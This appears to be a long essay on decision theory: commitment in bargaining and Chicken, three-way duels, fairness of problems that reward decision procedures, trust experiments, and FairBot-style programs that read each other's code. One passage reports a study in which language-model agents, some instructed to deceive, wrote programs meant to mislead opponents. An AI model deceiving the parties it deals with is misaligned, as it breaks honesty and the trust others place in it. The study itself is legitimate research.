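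An earlier article, *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), illustrates the mechanism with numbers. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to convince the seller that he won't pay more than $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller would rather accept $16,000 than lose the sale, the buyer gets the house at that price.

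The tactic can fail. The seller might track down the third party and pay a small sum to have the bet canceled. If he has already committed himself to $19,000, there is no sale. When each party can see the other's commitments, the first to commit wins. When they bargain by letter, both may commit themselves before either letter arrives.

Ann could remove her own steering wheel first, or adopt a policy of never swerving for someone who has removed his. If Bob knows about this policy and cares about his life, he keeps his wheel on. Suppose that both drivers swerve if the policy deters Bob, and crash if it doesn't. Ann then gets 0 if they swerve and −10 if they crash, compared with a certain −1 for giving way, so the policy has the higher expected payoff only if she is more than 90% sure that it will work.

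Bob may have reasoned in the same way about her. DiGiovanni points out that when two updateless agents each ignore the other's demand, they are back to playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves. The more each expects the other to swerve, the more reason she has to go straight, and the two may have different expectations.

Ann's loss is therefore a poor argument that good reasoning is harmful. She loses because she still has a choice when Bob no longer does, and Bob knows she will use it sensibly. Schelling notes that it may be perfectly rational to wish for the power to suspend some of one's rational abilities in some situations.

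### When others know that a player is informed

Someone making a decision alone can't expect to lose by receiving accurate information for free, because she can always ignore it. In some games, such as Chicken, having the information can hurt her because other players know she has it and may change what they do.

Suppose neither driver can see what the other is doing. One equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither driver could improve on by changing only her own) is for both to go straight with probability 10%. Swerving and going straight then have the same expected payoff for each driver, −0.1.

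Now give Ann a camera that shows her Bob's move in time for her to respond. Her payoff depends on whether he knows about it:

- **Bob doesn't know.** He still goes straight 10% of the time. Ann swerves when he goes straight and goes straight when he swerves, so she averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = +0.8.
- **Bob knows.** He goes straight every time, because he expects Ann to see this and swerve. She gets −1.

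She gains 0.9 from the camera if it is secret and loses 0.9 if Bob knows about it. In his essay, Schelling makes the same point about bargaining by letter. A party may have the advantage if everyone knows that messages can't reach him, because the other party's commitment can't deter him from making his own.

Ann could avoid this loss by hiding the camera, letting Bob see her cover the lens, or leaving it running but convincing him that she ignores it. The demand game has the same structure, with the agent's simulation of the human in place of the camera. If the human hadn't heard that his opponent was a powerful predictor, he would have had less reason to write 9, and the agent could have benefited from its foresight.

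### A duel between three people

Chris_Leong had in mind games where players remove someone for being too rational. The closest well-known case is a shooting puzzle. In the version given by Futility Closet (2010), a website of curiosities, three people, A, B and C, take turns firing in that order until only one is left alive. A hits the target 1/3 of the time, B hits it 2/3 of the time, and C never misses. Everyone knows this, and each wants to be the survivor.

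It helps to start with what happens when two people remain. Suppose the one about to fire has hit chance *x* and the other has hit chance *y*. The first shooter wins immediately with probability *x*. If both miss, which has probability (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*), they are back where they started. Ferguson, in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, derives the first shooter's overall chance of winning from this:

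*x* / (*x* + *y* − *xy*)

If A fires first against B, A's chance is (1/3) ÷ (7/9) = 3/7, which leaves B with 4/7.

Now suppose all three are alive and it is C's turn. C will kill one opponent and then face a single shot from the other. A is less likely to hit than B, so C kills B. B knows this, so he must fire at C when he gets the chance. If he misses or fires at A instead, C will kill him.

A moves first. If A deliberately fires into the air, there are two possibilities:

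- B hits C, with probability 2/3. A then fires first against B and survives with probability 3/7.
- B misses, with probability 1/3. C kills B, and A gets one shot at C, which hits with probability 1/3. If it misses, C kills A.

The chances of survival are therefore:

- A: 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or about 40%
- B: 2/3 × 4/7 = 24/63, or about 38%
- C: 1/3 × 2/3 = 14/63, or about 22%

A would do worse by aiming at anyone. If A fires at C and hits, B gets the first shot in the remaining duel, and A survives with probability only 1/7. If A misses, the game continues as before. A's overall chance is 1/3 × 1/7 + 2/3 × 25/63 = 59/189, or about 31%. Firing at B lowers it to about 26%, because C kills A if A hits B. A, the worst shot, is therefore the most likely to survive, by missing on purpose. C is the least likely to survive despite being the best shot, because B has to shoot at C before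 C can fire.

Game theorists call a shooting contest among three players a truel. According to *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel*, D. Marc Kilgour showed in 1975 that the least accurate player has the best chance of survival across a wide range of abilities, because the two stronger players do best to target each other. Amengual and Toral (2006) review the main results in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*. The weakest player can also have the best chance when the firing order is random, as in a version by Martin Shubik that Ferguson describes. In that version, players with hit chances of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 survive with probabilities of 0.296, 0.333 and 0.370 respectively, so the more accurate a player is, the less likely they are to survive.

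The strongest player doesn't always do worst, however. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* constructs an equilibrium in which that player has the best chance of surviving. It requires the two stronger players to act before the weakest, and it assumes that everyone gets nothing if all three decline to fire in succession. The strongest player holds fire as long as the middle one hasn't attacked. The middle player sometimes holds fire too, which forces the weakest to shoot at someone. The same game also has the usual equilibrium, in which the two stronger players target each other. Whether the strongest player does badly therefore depends partly on what the players expect of one another.

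C can also improve on 22% by swapping her pistol, in full view of the others, for one slightly less accurate than A's. As the worst shot, she can fire into the air while A and B fight, and then take the first shot at the winner. By Ferguson's formula, she survives about half the time. Ferguson also analyzes a version of Shubik's game in which the players choose their accuracy one after another. The first chooses 0.5, the second chooses 1, and the third chooses slightly less than 0.5. The third player does best, winning with a probability of about 5/12.

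C would do better still by only pretending to have the worse pistol, because her marksmanship is a great advantage as long as nobody else knows about it. If A and B believed her, they would fight each other while she waited. She would then kill the winner with her first real shot, so her chance of survival would rise to 100%.

Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000), in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, study truels, or three-person duels, in which no player ever misses. They find that it is never an equilibrium for all three to hold their fire. But when the players fire simultaneously and can enforce agreements, a pact not to shoot is stable, in the sense that no player or group can break away and be sure of a better result. Without enforcement, each player has to worry that the others will shoot anyway.

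Marksmanship is only partly comparable to rationality. All three players reason equally well, and C's disadvantage doesn't come from reasoning well. Her hit chance depends on her equipment and skill, and it would be the same whether she followed CDT, FDT or any other rule. A's advantage, however, depends on reasoning well enough to miss on purpose. If A reasoned worse and fired at C, A's chance of winning would fall from 40% to 31%.

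The duel supports Chris_Leong's claim to the extent that reasoning ability is like a weapon. A firm may want to keep a brilliant strategist out of a market because she would beat it there later, and it would react the same way to a dull rival with enough money. It is also easier for a duelist to prove that he has picked up a bad pistol than for a strategist to prove that she has become bad at strategy.

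### What the opponent responds to

These games differ in what the opponent responds to, which may be an act she predicts, the agent's policy, an ability she knows the agent has, or the agent's decision procedure. This affects whether a game is fair in the sense that payoffs depend only on the agent's choices and policies.

| Case | What the other party responds to | Fair in this sense? |
|---|---|---|
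| Newcomb's problem | A predicted act | Yes, if the predictor is equally reliable for everyone |
| Demand game | A policy of giving the best reply to any forecast | Yes, if the human would treat any agent with that policy alike |
| Chicken with a visible commitment | A policy of swerving for anyone who can't | Yes, on the same condition |
| Chicken with a known camera | A known ability to see, and a policy of acting on it | Only if the camera counts as part of the setting |
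| Three-way duel | A known ability to shoot | Only if the pistol and the skill count as part of the setting |
| Alphabetizer's reward | The decision procedure itself | No |

We can test whether an opponent is responding to an agent's policy or its procedure by imagining a replacement that reasons differently but would give the same answers. Someone who rewards agents for choosing alphabetically would treat the replacement differently, but Bob would not, because he cares only whether Ann will swerve.

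The demand game may be fair or unfair, depending on why the human writes 9. He has only heard about UDT and hasn't examined the agent's policy. If he would write 9 against anything that answers 10 − *n*, the game is fair. If he writes 9 against any agent labeled "UDT", including one that always answers 5, he is responding to the label, and the game is unfair because agents do worse for using a particular procedure. People usually have to guess an agent's policy from its reputation, so the fairness of the same bargain can vary from person to person.

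The duel puts good marksmen at a disadvantage because their opponents respond to a known ability. That seems unfair, since an ability isn't a choice, but the duel doesn't discriminate between the decision theories the marksmen follow. To compare the theories, we can put a follower of each in C's place with C's pistol. Each would face the same problem, and any who chose the same shots would have the same 22% chance.

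### Avoidable and unavoidable punishment

A loss is avoidable if another available policy would have done better against the same opponents, given how they would have responded to it. This depends on the opponents as well as the agent. In the demand game, the agent's poor result is avoidable if the human adjusts to a policy of answering 5. If he writes 9 no matter what, no agent could get more than $1 from him.

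A loss the agent could have avoided is a weaker reason for excluding a problem than one she couldn't. The best argument for not counting an FDT follower's loss to the alphabet's admirer was that none of her options would have earned the million. That argument doesn't apply to Ann if she could have covered her camera. Followers of a theory that recommends covering the camera will do better than followers of one that doesn't, and the difference will come from what they do. Ann, as described, can only swerve or go straight, which is a reason not to blame her for swerving once Bob has removed his wheel. But it doesn't excuse a theory that could have guided her earlier and gave her no reason to prepare.

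If C can't hide her skill, change her pistol or make a binding agreement, she may be unable to avoid her poor chances. But if followers of every theory would have the same chances in her place, counting the result doesn't change how the theories rank. The case for exclusion is strongest when a loss is both unavoidable and limited to followers of one theory. The alphabetizer's reward meets both conditions as long as an agent can't change its reasoning in time.

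Timing can make it hard to say what was avoidable. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who can predict an agent perfectly from its source code. He has a computer virus that would cost him and the agent at least $150 million each. Once he releases it, only a payment of $100 million from the agent can stop it. He is cautious, so he releases it only if he is quite sure the agent will pay.

A CDT agent that learns the virus has been released pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the agent's policy were to refuse, the researcher wouldn't release it, and the agent would lose nothing. CDT itself recommends that the agent bind itself to refuse, if it can do so before the researcher obtains its code.

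In a second version, the researcher already has a copy of the agent's original code, but the agent can still modify itself before he decides. The agent would benefit from making itself refuse, because he could predict this change from the original code. But an agent that follows CDT regards his prediction as causally independent of its current choice, so it sees no benefit in changing. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might even pay $49 million to avoid the change. A defender of CDT can insist that this choice is rational, but can't excuse the loss by saying that the agent had no way to avoid it.

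## Evidence that others respond to how a decision is made

The predictor who rewards alphabetizers is imaginary, and it is hard to tell whether real people and programs do anything similar, because two different motives can look the same from the outside. A landlord may prefer tenants who sign a lease without haggling because he finds haggling vulgar, or because he has noticed that hagglers tend to pay late. In the first case, he rewards a way of deciding for its own sake. In the second, he uses it to forecast what a tenant will do, much like the predictor in Newcomb's problem. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, only a response to the decision procedure itself makes a problem unfair. To identify real-world unfairness, we therefore need to know both whether people care how others decide and why.

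### Helping without checking the cost

People often help others without weighing what they would lose against what they would gain. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, point out that theories of reciprocity, which hold that people help today in order to benefit tomorrow, imply that people should always weigh the two. They propose that people help without calculating because it makes a good impression on anyone watching.

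Jordan and colleagues ran two experiments with economic games. In one, participants chose whether to find out exactly what helping would cost them. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both, participants were more likely to help without calculating when other people could see how they decided. Observers correctly judged those who did so to be more trustworthy.

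Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, repeated the cost-checking experiment with 1,306 pairs of participants from the UK. It worked as follows:

1. Both members of a pair, A and B, read about someone who had entrusted 10p to a stranger and got nothing back. A received 10p and could spend some of it to give the victim 15p. A knew only that this would cost between nothing and 10p, and could check the exact cost (always 5p) before deciding.
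2. B received 10p and chose how much of it to send to A. The experimenters tripled whatever B sent.
3. A chose what share of the tripled money to return to B.

In half of the pairs, B could take into account whether A had checked the cost. B then named an amount for each thing A might have done, including one for a helper who had checked and another for a helper who hadn't. Comparing these two amounts holds the act fixed and varies only how A decided. In a parallel experiment with different participants, A could pay to take 15p from the cheat instead of helping the victim.

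| | Didn't check the cost | Checked the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Share of B's money sent to helpers | 63.4% | 60.6% |
| Share of the tripled money returned by helpers | 48.7% | 43.5% |
| Share of B's money sent to punishers | 48.8% | 51.5% |
| Share of the tripled money returned by punishers | 46.1% | 43.8% |

Among participants in A's role, 78% checked the cost of helping when B couldn't see whether they had checked, but only 69% did when B could see. Some people evidently expect others to think less of them for calculating, so they avoid useful information, as Ann does when she covers her camera.

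Observers didn't clearly do what these people expected. They sent 2.8 percentage points more to helpers who hadn't checked, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time if checking had no effect. A Bayesian analysis of the same data favored an effect by a factor of 6. Among observers who got at least seven of eight comprehension questions right, the gap was 5.6 points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time. Engeler and Raihani call this evidence mixed. For the original study, *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, FORRT's atlas of replications lists one attempt, by Holzmeister and colleagues (2024), and records it as failed.

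The difference in what helpers returned is much clearer. Those who hadn't checked returned 5.2 points more, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance. For every £1 that B sent, helpers returned an average of £1.46 if they hadn't checked and £1.31 if they had. An observer who cared only about money would therefore have a reason to prefer people who don't check, even if she didn't object to calculation.

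The results for punishers also fit the idea that observers are forecasting. Among punishers, checking the cost did little to predict how much A would return, and observers showed no clear preference for those who hadn't checked. If anything, they sent slightly more to those who had. Checking reduced trust in helpers more than in punishers, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Someone who simply disliked calculation would presumably dislike it in both. But the differences are small, and they don't rule out a mild dislike of people who calculate before helping.

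Someone who predicts people's behavior from how they decide can still treat them unequally. The amount helpers returned varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation of almost 20 points. If the returns followed a bell curve, there would be only about a 57% chance that a randomly chosen helper who hadn't checked would return more than a randomly chosen helper who had. Many helpers who checked would have returned at least as much as a typical helper who didn't. If B sends less to everyone who checks, some of them get less than others who would make the same choice in the trust game. That would make the trust game decision-contaminated, like the realistic version of Parfit's hitchhiker problem.

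A small change to the experiment would separate the two motives. A chooses what share to return without knowing how much B will send, so the experimenters could show B that share before she decides. If B still sent less when A had checked the cost, she would be responding to the checking itself.

### Motives and moral rules

People also judge the same generous act differently depending on whether it could have been strategic. Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014), in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, had participants choose between a generous and a mean way of splitting money with someone else. Only some knew from the start that a trust game would follow and that their choice might matter in it. In the trust game, a generous choice won more trust if the person who made it hadn't known the game was coming, and if the other player could be sure that the choice had really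 happened.

This is a response to something behind the act, but it is also a good way to predict what someone will do. A person who knows that a trust game is coming has a reason to be generous even if he plans to keep the money later, so generosity is better evidence of character when the person doesn't know. Gambetta and Przepiorka also found that ungenerous participants lied about their choice when they could, and then proved untrustworthy.

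Forecasting might even explain why people reward behavior that seems pointless. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* presents a model in which people decide whether to contribute to a joint project, and others then decide whether to trust them. Patient people are more likely both to contribute and to repay trust later, so a contribution is evidence that someone will repay. In the model, this is true even if the contribution benefits nobody, as with certain displays of loyalty. In principle, a person who trusted only alphabetizers could be using alphabetizing as a loyalty test, if disloyal people found it harder to put up with.

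A second group of experiments is about moral rules. A deontologist holds that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong whatever their results, while a consequentialist judges acts by their results. Researchers often tell them apart by asking whether it would be right to kill one person to save five. The main finding of Everett, Pizarro and Crockett's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (2016) was that people trust deontologists more than consequentialists in social dilemma games. Bostyn and Roets confirmed this in 2017, according to FORRT's entry on the 2016 paper.

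The preference has exceptions. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* notes that earlier studies used a limited set of dilemmas, and examines five features that might matter, such as whether the harm comes from acting or from failing to act. (Utilitarians are the best-known kind of consequentialist.)

These experiments are weaker evidence than the cost-checking ones that people respond to how a decision is made, because someone who refuses to kill one person to save five would also act differently from someone who agrees. Observers may trust the person who refuses more because of what she would do, regardless of how she decided. A better experiment would compare two people who both refuse, one because a rule forbids killing and the other because she has calculated that refusing leads to better results.

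In Crockett and Kahneman's *Deontology Or Trustworthiness?* (2016), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asks whether people are wired to like those who take a deontological position or those who are trustworthy, and says that these don't seem to be the same. He also suggests that a consequentialist might worry a potential partner because she might, under some circumstances, decide to break a rule when dealing with that partner. Crockett answers that people can't see inside one another's heads, so they infer trustworthiness from the judgments and decisions they observe. Her co-author Pizarro similarly said in a press release published by Newswise that people like rule-followers because the rules stress respect for the wishes of others, not because rule-followers are sticklers.

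Both researchers interpret their finding as a kind of forecasting. *Inference of Trustworthiness From Intuitive Moral Judgments* adds that rule-based intuitions may have evolved because they made people more attractive as partners. If so, other people's forecasts helped shape how humans decide, even though nobody valued the decision procedure for its own sake.

### Programs that read each other's code

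We can find out exactly what computer programs respond to, whereas with human observers we have to infer it. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study a prisoner's dilemma in which each player is a program that reads the other's source code before cooperating or defecting (betraying the other). In a common version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

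The simplest way to cooperate safely is to cooperate only with an exact copy of oneself. Barasz and colleagues call a program that does this CliqueBot. It never cooperates with a program that defects against it, but it responds to differences in the other program's text that don't affect behavior. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of CliqueBot defecting against a copy of itself with a tiny, irrelevant change, such as an added comment.

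FairBot instead looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, and it isn't obvious that either will ever find a proof. Let *A* mean "the first FairBot cooperates" and *B* mean "the second FairBot cooperates", with □ again meaning "it is provable that". From the way the programs work, we have:

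□*A* → *B*

□*B* → *A*

If *A* and *B* are both provable, then both are true:

□(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*)

It follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic, that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Suppose a formal system that includes the usual axioms of arithmetic can prove that a statement is true if it is provable. By the theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. So there is a proof that both FairBots cooperate, and both cooperate because they find it. A practical version that searches only for proofs up to a certain length also cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same theorem to show that a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by submitting a different program.

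The two FairBots may differ in their source code and even in their programming language. FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, although it could safely defect and get 5 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore introduce PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot, which always defects.

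| The other program | CliqueBot's choice | FairBot's choice | PrudentBot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of itself | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| A program that provably behaves like it but has a different text | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| CooperateBot | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| DefectBot | Defect | Defect | Defect |

The second row is an exact version of the test that replaces an agent with one that reasons differently but gives the same answers. Barasz and colleagues prove that FairBot, PrudentBot and every other program of the same general type pass it, meaning they treat two opponents alike whenever those opponents provably behave identically. CliqueBot fails, so its opponents face an unfair problem.

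PrudentBot is a harder case for definitions of fairness. CooperateBot and FairBot both cooperate with PrudentBot, but it cooperates only with FairBot. The difference is what they would do against DefectBot, which isn't in the game. This is fair under Arbital's definition, which covers whole policies, but arguably not under Yudkowsky and Soares's, which covers only behavior in the dilemma at hand. PrudentBot checks this to avoid cooperating needlessly with programs that would cooperate anyway, not to spite them.

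A program can respond only to behavior and still respond in a way that makes no sense. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot, so it rewards programs that let a third party exploit them. This is about as perverse as the mind reader who pays people for being would-be two-boxers.

### Language models as programmers

Researchers wrote FairBot and similar programs to prove theorems. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) examines what happens when language models write and read such programs.

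Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models can forecast behavior from code. The models read 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and had to say whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. To find out how much the models relied on wording, the researchers also gave them a version with the comments removed and every name in the code replaced by a random string. The best of the twelve models, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time on the original code and 84.2% of the time on the altered code, so it was mostly forecasting from what the code does.

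Some weaker models relied more on names. On the scrambled code, Qwen 2.5 Coder's accuracy fell from 68.5% to 49.8% when it had to answer immediately, and from 83.0% to 75.9% when it could reason step by step first. A reader that doesn't work through the code may therefore respond partly to its wording, even if it is only trying to predict behavior. It could then treat two programs differently even though they would do the same thing, like the human observers who rely on cost-checking.

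In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 played each other in pairs. In each round, an agent planned a strategy in words and then wrote a program, which played either ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or a game about collecting coins. From the second round on, agents could read the program their opponent had submitted in the previous round. Some agents were told only to maximize their own payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. Each pairing went through ten of these programming rounds, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner repeated the whole process ten times.

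The programs used their opponents' code most in the first round and far less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents increasingly wrote simple programs similar to tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Such a program responds only to the other player's past moves, regardless of how that player chose them.

The agents still paid attention to each other's programs between rounds. Another model, GPT-4o, classified their strategies from the second round on, and only 9.9% showed no link to the opponent's previous program. The rest exploited an apparent weakness, defended against a tactic, copied something or tried to mislead. Most of these strategies seem to be attempts to predict behavior and take advantage of the prediction. Attempts to mislead are different because they rely on the reader judging a program by something other than what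 it will do. Only the agents instructed to deceive tried this often, and they didn't do much better than their opponents.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to calculate how a mixed population would change if successful types became more common. Starting from equal numbers, the plain payoff-maximizers took over in the coin game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of non-deceptive agents and a population of deceptive ones could each be stable. So the best way of deciding in such a tournament depends on the game, even when nobody rewards a way of deciding directly. These results come from one model playing two-player games with fully visible code, and real agents will often have to judge each other with much less information.

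### How often each response occurs

Weighting problems by how often they arise requires knowing how often people or programs reward a procedure for its own sake, which none of these studies measures. They do allow a rough comparison between responses to procedures and responses to acts. Engeler and Raihani's observers sent helpers who hadn't checked the cost 14.6 percentage points more than punishers who hadn't checked. The gap was 9.1 points among those who had. Checking changed the amount sent by less than 3 points in either experiment. At least in a short online game for pennies, the act affected observers' responses several times more than how the person decided on it.

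Whether programs respond to how a decision is made depends on who writes them. Barasz and colleagues say we shouldn't expect a TrollBot to arise naturally, but they offer this as a judgment and leave open whether it can be made precise. CliqueBot is more plausible. They credit Howard, McAfee and Tennenholtz with each introducing a program that works like it, and comparing two texts is far easier than searching for a proof. They also warn against drawing direct conclusions about humans, who are much worse at reading each other than these programs are. They think governments and corporations may be closer to their model, but that applying it to them isn't straightforward either.

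The programs that language models write would be a good place to measure this. A researcher could run each program against an opponent, then against the same opponent with the names and comments in its code changed. A program that changed its move would be responding to the text. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of code use can't reveal this, because it counts a program that searches for a suspicious word the same as one that works out what its opponent will do.

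## No theory does best everywhere, so should problems be excluded or weighted?

There is a short proof that no decision theory lets its followers come out ahead against every person or program that punishes a way of deciding, however rare such punishment is.

Suppose someone can tell followers of a decision theory, T, from followers of a rival, R. She pays every follower of R $100 and fines every follower of T $100, whatever they do when they meet her. T's followers do worse than R's, so T isn't the best theory for this problem. Since T could be any theory, no theory is best for every problem.

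If T and R recommend different options in some decision, she doesn't need to know how people reason. Like the mind reader who pays would-be two-boxers, she can reward people who would choose what R recommends without making them face that decision. But she can't guarantee the same result by responding only to choices people make in front of her, because a follower of T could then make the choice she rewards. The proof therefore relies on problems that many definitions of fairness exclude.

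It also doesn't show how good T is overall. T's followers might do best in 999 of 1,000 problems and lose only in the one with the woman and the fines.

### A painted rock against a decision theory

A forum post titled *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* reaches the same conclusion with a more natural opponent, another follower of the same theory. LDT stands for logical decision theory, a family that includes FDT and UDT. The game is the demand game, except that each player must ask for at least $1. One player follows LDT, and we want to know what kind of player would do best against them.

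A follower of CDT does badly there, because the LDT player asks for $9 and leaves her $1. A second follower of LDT does better, but since he and the LDT player reason in exactly the same way, they must do equally well on average. They can't share more than $10, so he averages at most $5. A rock with "$9" painted on it gets more than either of them, because the LDT player realizes that the number won't change and asks for $1, leaving $9 for the rock.

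The post extends this to any agent X, whatever theory it follows, by considering what X does when it plays against the rock:

- If X always asks for $1, let the problem be a game against X. In that problem, X itself averages at most $5, while the rock gets $9.
- If X sometimes asks for more than $1, let the problem be a game against the rock. X gets nothing whenever it asks for more, so it averages less than $1. A rock with "$1" painted on it always gets $1.

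LDT agents could refuse unfair demands at random, like the agent with the coin in the demand game. But to keep the $9 rock's average below $5, they must accept its demand less than five-ninths of the time. They then average less than 56 cents against it, while the $1 rock would get $1.

A game against a painted rock is fair by the usual definitions, because the payoff depends only on the number the player names. It is less clear whether a game against X is fair. One commenter objected that an LDT player who gives way to a natural rock, but not to an agent who decided to imitate one, is responding to the agent's algorithm. The post's author replied that if games against LDT's followers are unfair, then LDT shouldn't be among the eligible agents either. This reply goes too far, because a theory can give good advice on fair problems even if its followers treat other people unfairly. But anyone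 who recommends a theory widely should expect its followers to meet each other, so it would be odd to ignore how those meetings go.

None of this makes a rock a good decision-maker. Two $9 rocks that play each other get nothing.

### How this differs from the no-free-lunch theorems

Some readers called this result a no-free-lunch theorem, but that name belongs to a group of results about search and machine learning. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) explains that if every possible problem is equally likely, all algorithms do equally well on average.

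For example, suppose someone is looking for a coin in two drawers. There could be no coins, a coin only in the left drawer, a coin only in the right drawer, or a coin in each. If these four arrangements are equally likely, the person will find a coin in the first drawer they open half the time, whether they start with the left or the right.

The theorem for search generalizes this, assuming that there are finitely many places to look and finitely many possible values, and that every assignment of values to places is equally likely. An algorithm's score depends only on the values it has found, and only new places count. Under these assumptions, an algorithm that looks for the lowest point of a landscape by heading downhill does no better on average than one that heads uphill.

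*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) describes a similar result for classifiers, programs that learn to sort items into categories. Averaged over all probability distributions, no classifier does better on new items than random guessing. According to the text, this depends on treating all the distributions as equally likely.

In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition under which all search algorithms perform equally well on average over a finite set of equally likely problems. The set must be closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the values among the places searched always produces a problem in the set. For example, if a coin is in one of two drawers, the two possible locations form such a set. If the set includes only the problem with the coin in the right drawer, it isn't closed, and an algorithm that opens that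 drawer first does better. Igel and Toussaint report that sets of problems met in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

The proof about decision theories needs no assumption about which problems are likely, but its conclusion is weaker. It shows that every theory does worse than some rival on some problem, whereas the no-free-lunch theorems show that all algorithms tie on average. To conclude that decision theories also tie on average, we would need an assumption that we have no obvious reason to believe. We would have to assume, roughly, that for every person who punishes followers of FDT, there is an equally likely person who punishes followers of each rival just as severely.

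Every problem in the search theorem is also fair, in the sense that payoffs depend only on where the algorithm looks. The algorithms tie because they have no advance information about the payoffs, unlike Yudkowsky's Gloria, who knows exactly how her problem works. When agents are uncertain about their situation, excluding unfair problems isn't enough to tell us which theory will do best, because that also depends on which fair problems are likely.

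Wolpert says that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the distribution of problems it is used on. To justify favoring an algorithm, we must therefore argue that it does well on the problems that are common in the real world, not just that some problems are more common than others.

### The argument for exclusion

A defender of exclusion can use the impossibility proof in her own argument:

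1. Some people and programs punish others for how they decide.
2. No decision theory is safe from such punishment.
3. A loss that no theory is safe from says nothing about which theory is better.
4. So these losses shouldn't count when we compare theories.

Her first premise is true of programs, since CliqueBot defects against anything whose text differs from its own. For people, the evidence is mixed.

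The impossibility proof shows that no theory is safe in the sense that, for every theory, there could be someone who punishes its followers. It doesn't follow that followers of every theory are in equal danger, since a community might contain a hundred people who punish followers of FDT and nobody who punishes followers of CDT.

The third premise is plausible only if followers of every theory face equal danger. Thieves can steal any car, but they prefer some models, and a buyer may want to know which ones. Similarly, if people punish one theory's followers much more often than another's, that is useful to know when deciding which theory to adopt.

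The premise is easier to defend if a "better" theory is one that gives better advice. Greene (2018) develops a view of this kind in *Success-First Decision Theories*. On this view, a decision theorist imagines giving different theories to otherwise similar agents and works out how well each group would do on average, much as a pharmacist tests a drug. A theory is better to the extent that its followers do better, regardless of the abstract principles that support it. Greene calls such theories "success-first".

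An experiment counts only if its agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited ability to calculate, because otherwise their mistakes and limitations could affect the results. The conditions for reward or punishment also must not refer essentially to the theory an agent follows. Newcomb's problem meets this requirement, but a problem in which a demon kills everyone who follows CDT does not. Greene compares the demon to someone who poisons exactly those patients who receive a flu treatment. The poisoned patients would do worse than those on a placebo, but this wouldn't show that the treatment doesn't work against flu.

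This is a good reason to leave the demon out when we ask how useful CDT's advice is. But a doctor who knew about the poisoner should still not prescribe the treatment, because the doctor cares about what will happen to the patient, and the poison matters as much as a side effect would.

A defender of exclusion might add that agents have no say in which decision procedure they implement. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this claim as more plausible than the claim that agents have no say in their actions. But a programmer has a say in which procedure an agent uses, so the agent's lack of control is no reason for her to ignore the loss.

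Greene comes closer to the programmer's question when discussing agents with limited time and ability. For these agents, Greene judges theories by their weighted average success over a given set of problems, but thinks the rule against rewarding or punishing theories directly is important for almost all of this work too. Greene also suspects that no theory is best in every suitable experiment, so there may be no overall winner even if the demon is excluded.

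### The argument for counting them

The opposing argument starts from what an evaluation is for:

1. An evaluation of decision theories should tell us what works in the world.
2. The world contains people and programs that punish others for how they decide.
3. So problems that involve them should count.

The philosopher William MacAskill gives an extreme example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because its followers get more of what they want out of life. MacAskill answers that this depends on the world she lives in. If people there burned FDT's followers at the stake, he would hope she followed some other theory.

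In his less violent examples, the theory he would want her to follow also depends on the facts. Suppose that long-dead predictors have filled the boxes in Newcomb's problem. If he didn't know what was in them, he would hope that she followed EDT or FDT. If he knew and she didn't, he would hope that she followed CDT and took the extra $1,000.

In a 2026 version, a government passes a law to torture everyone who thinks FDT is correct. The same source includes a milder example from real life, in which academic philosophers think people are silly for adopting FDT, which makes the adopters sad.

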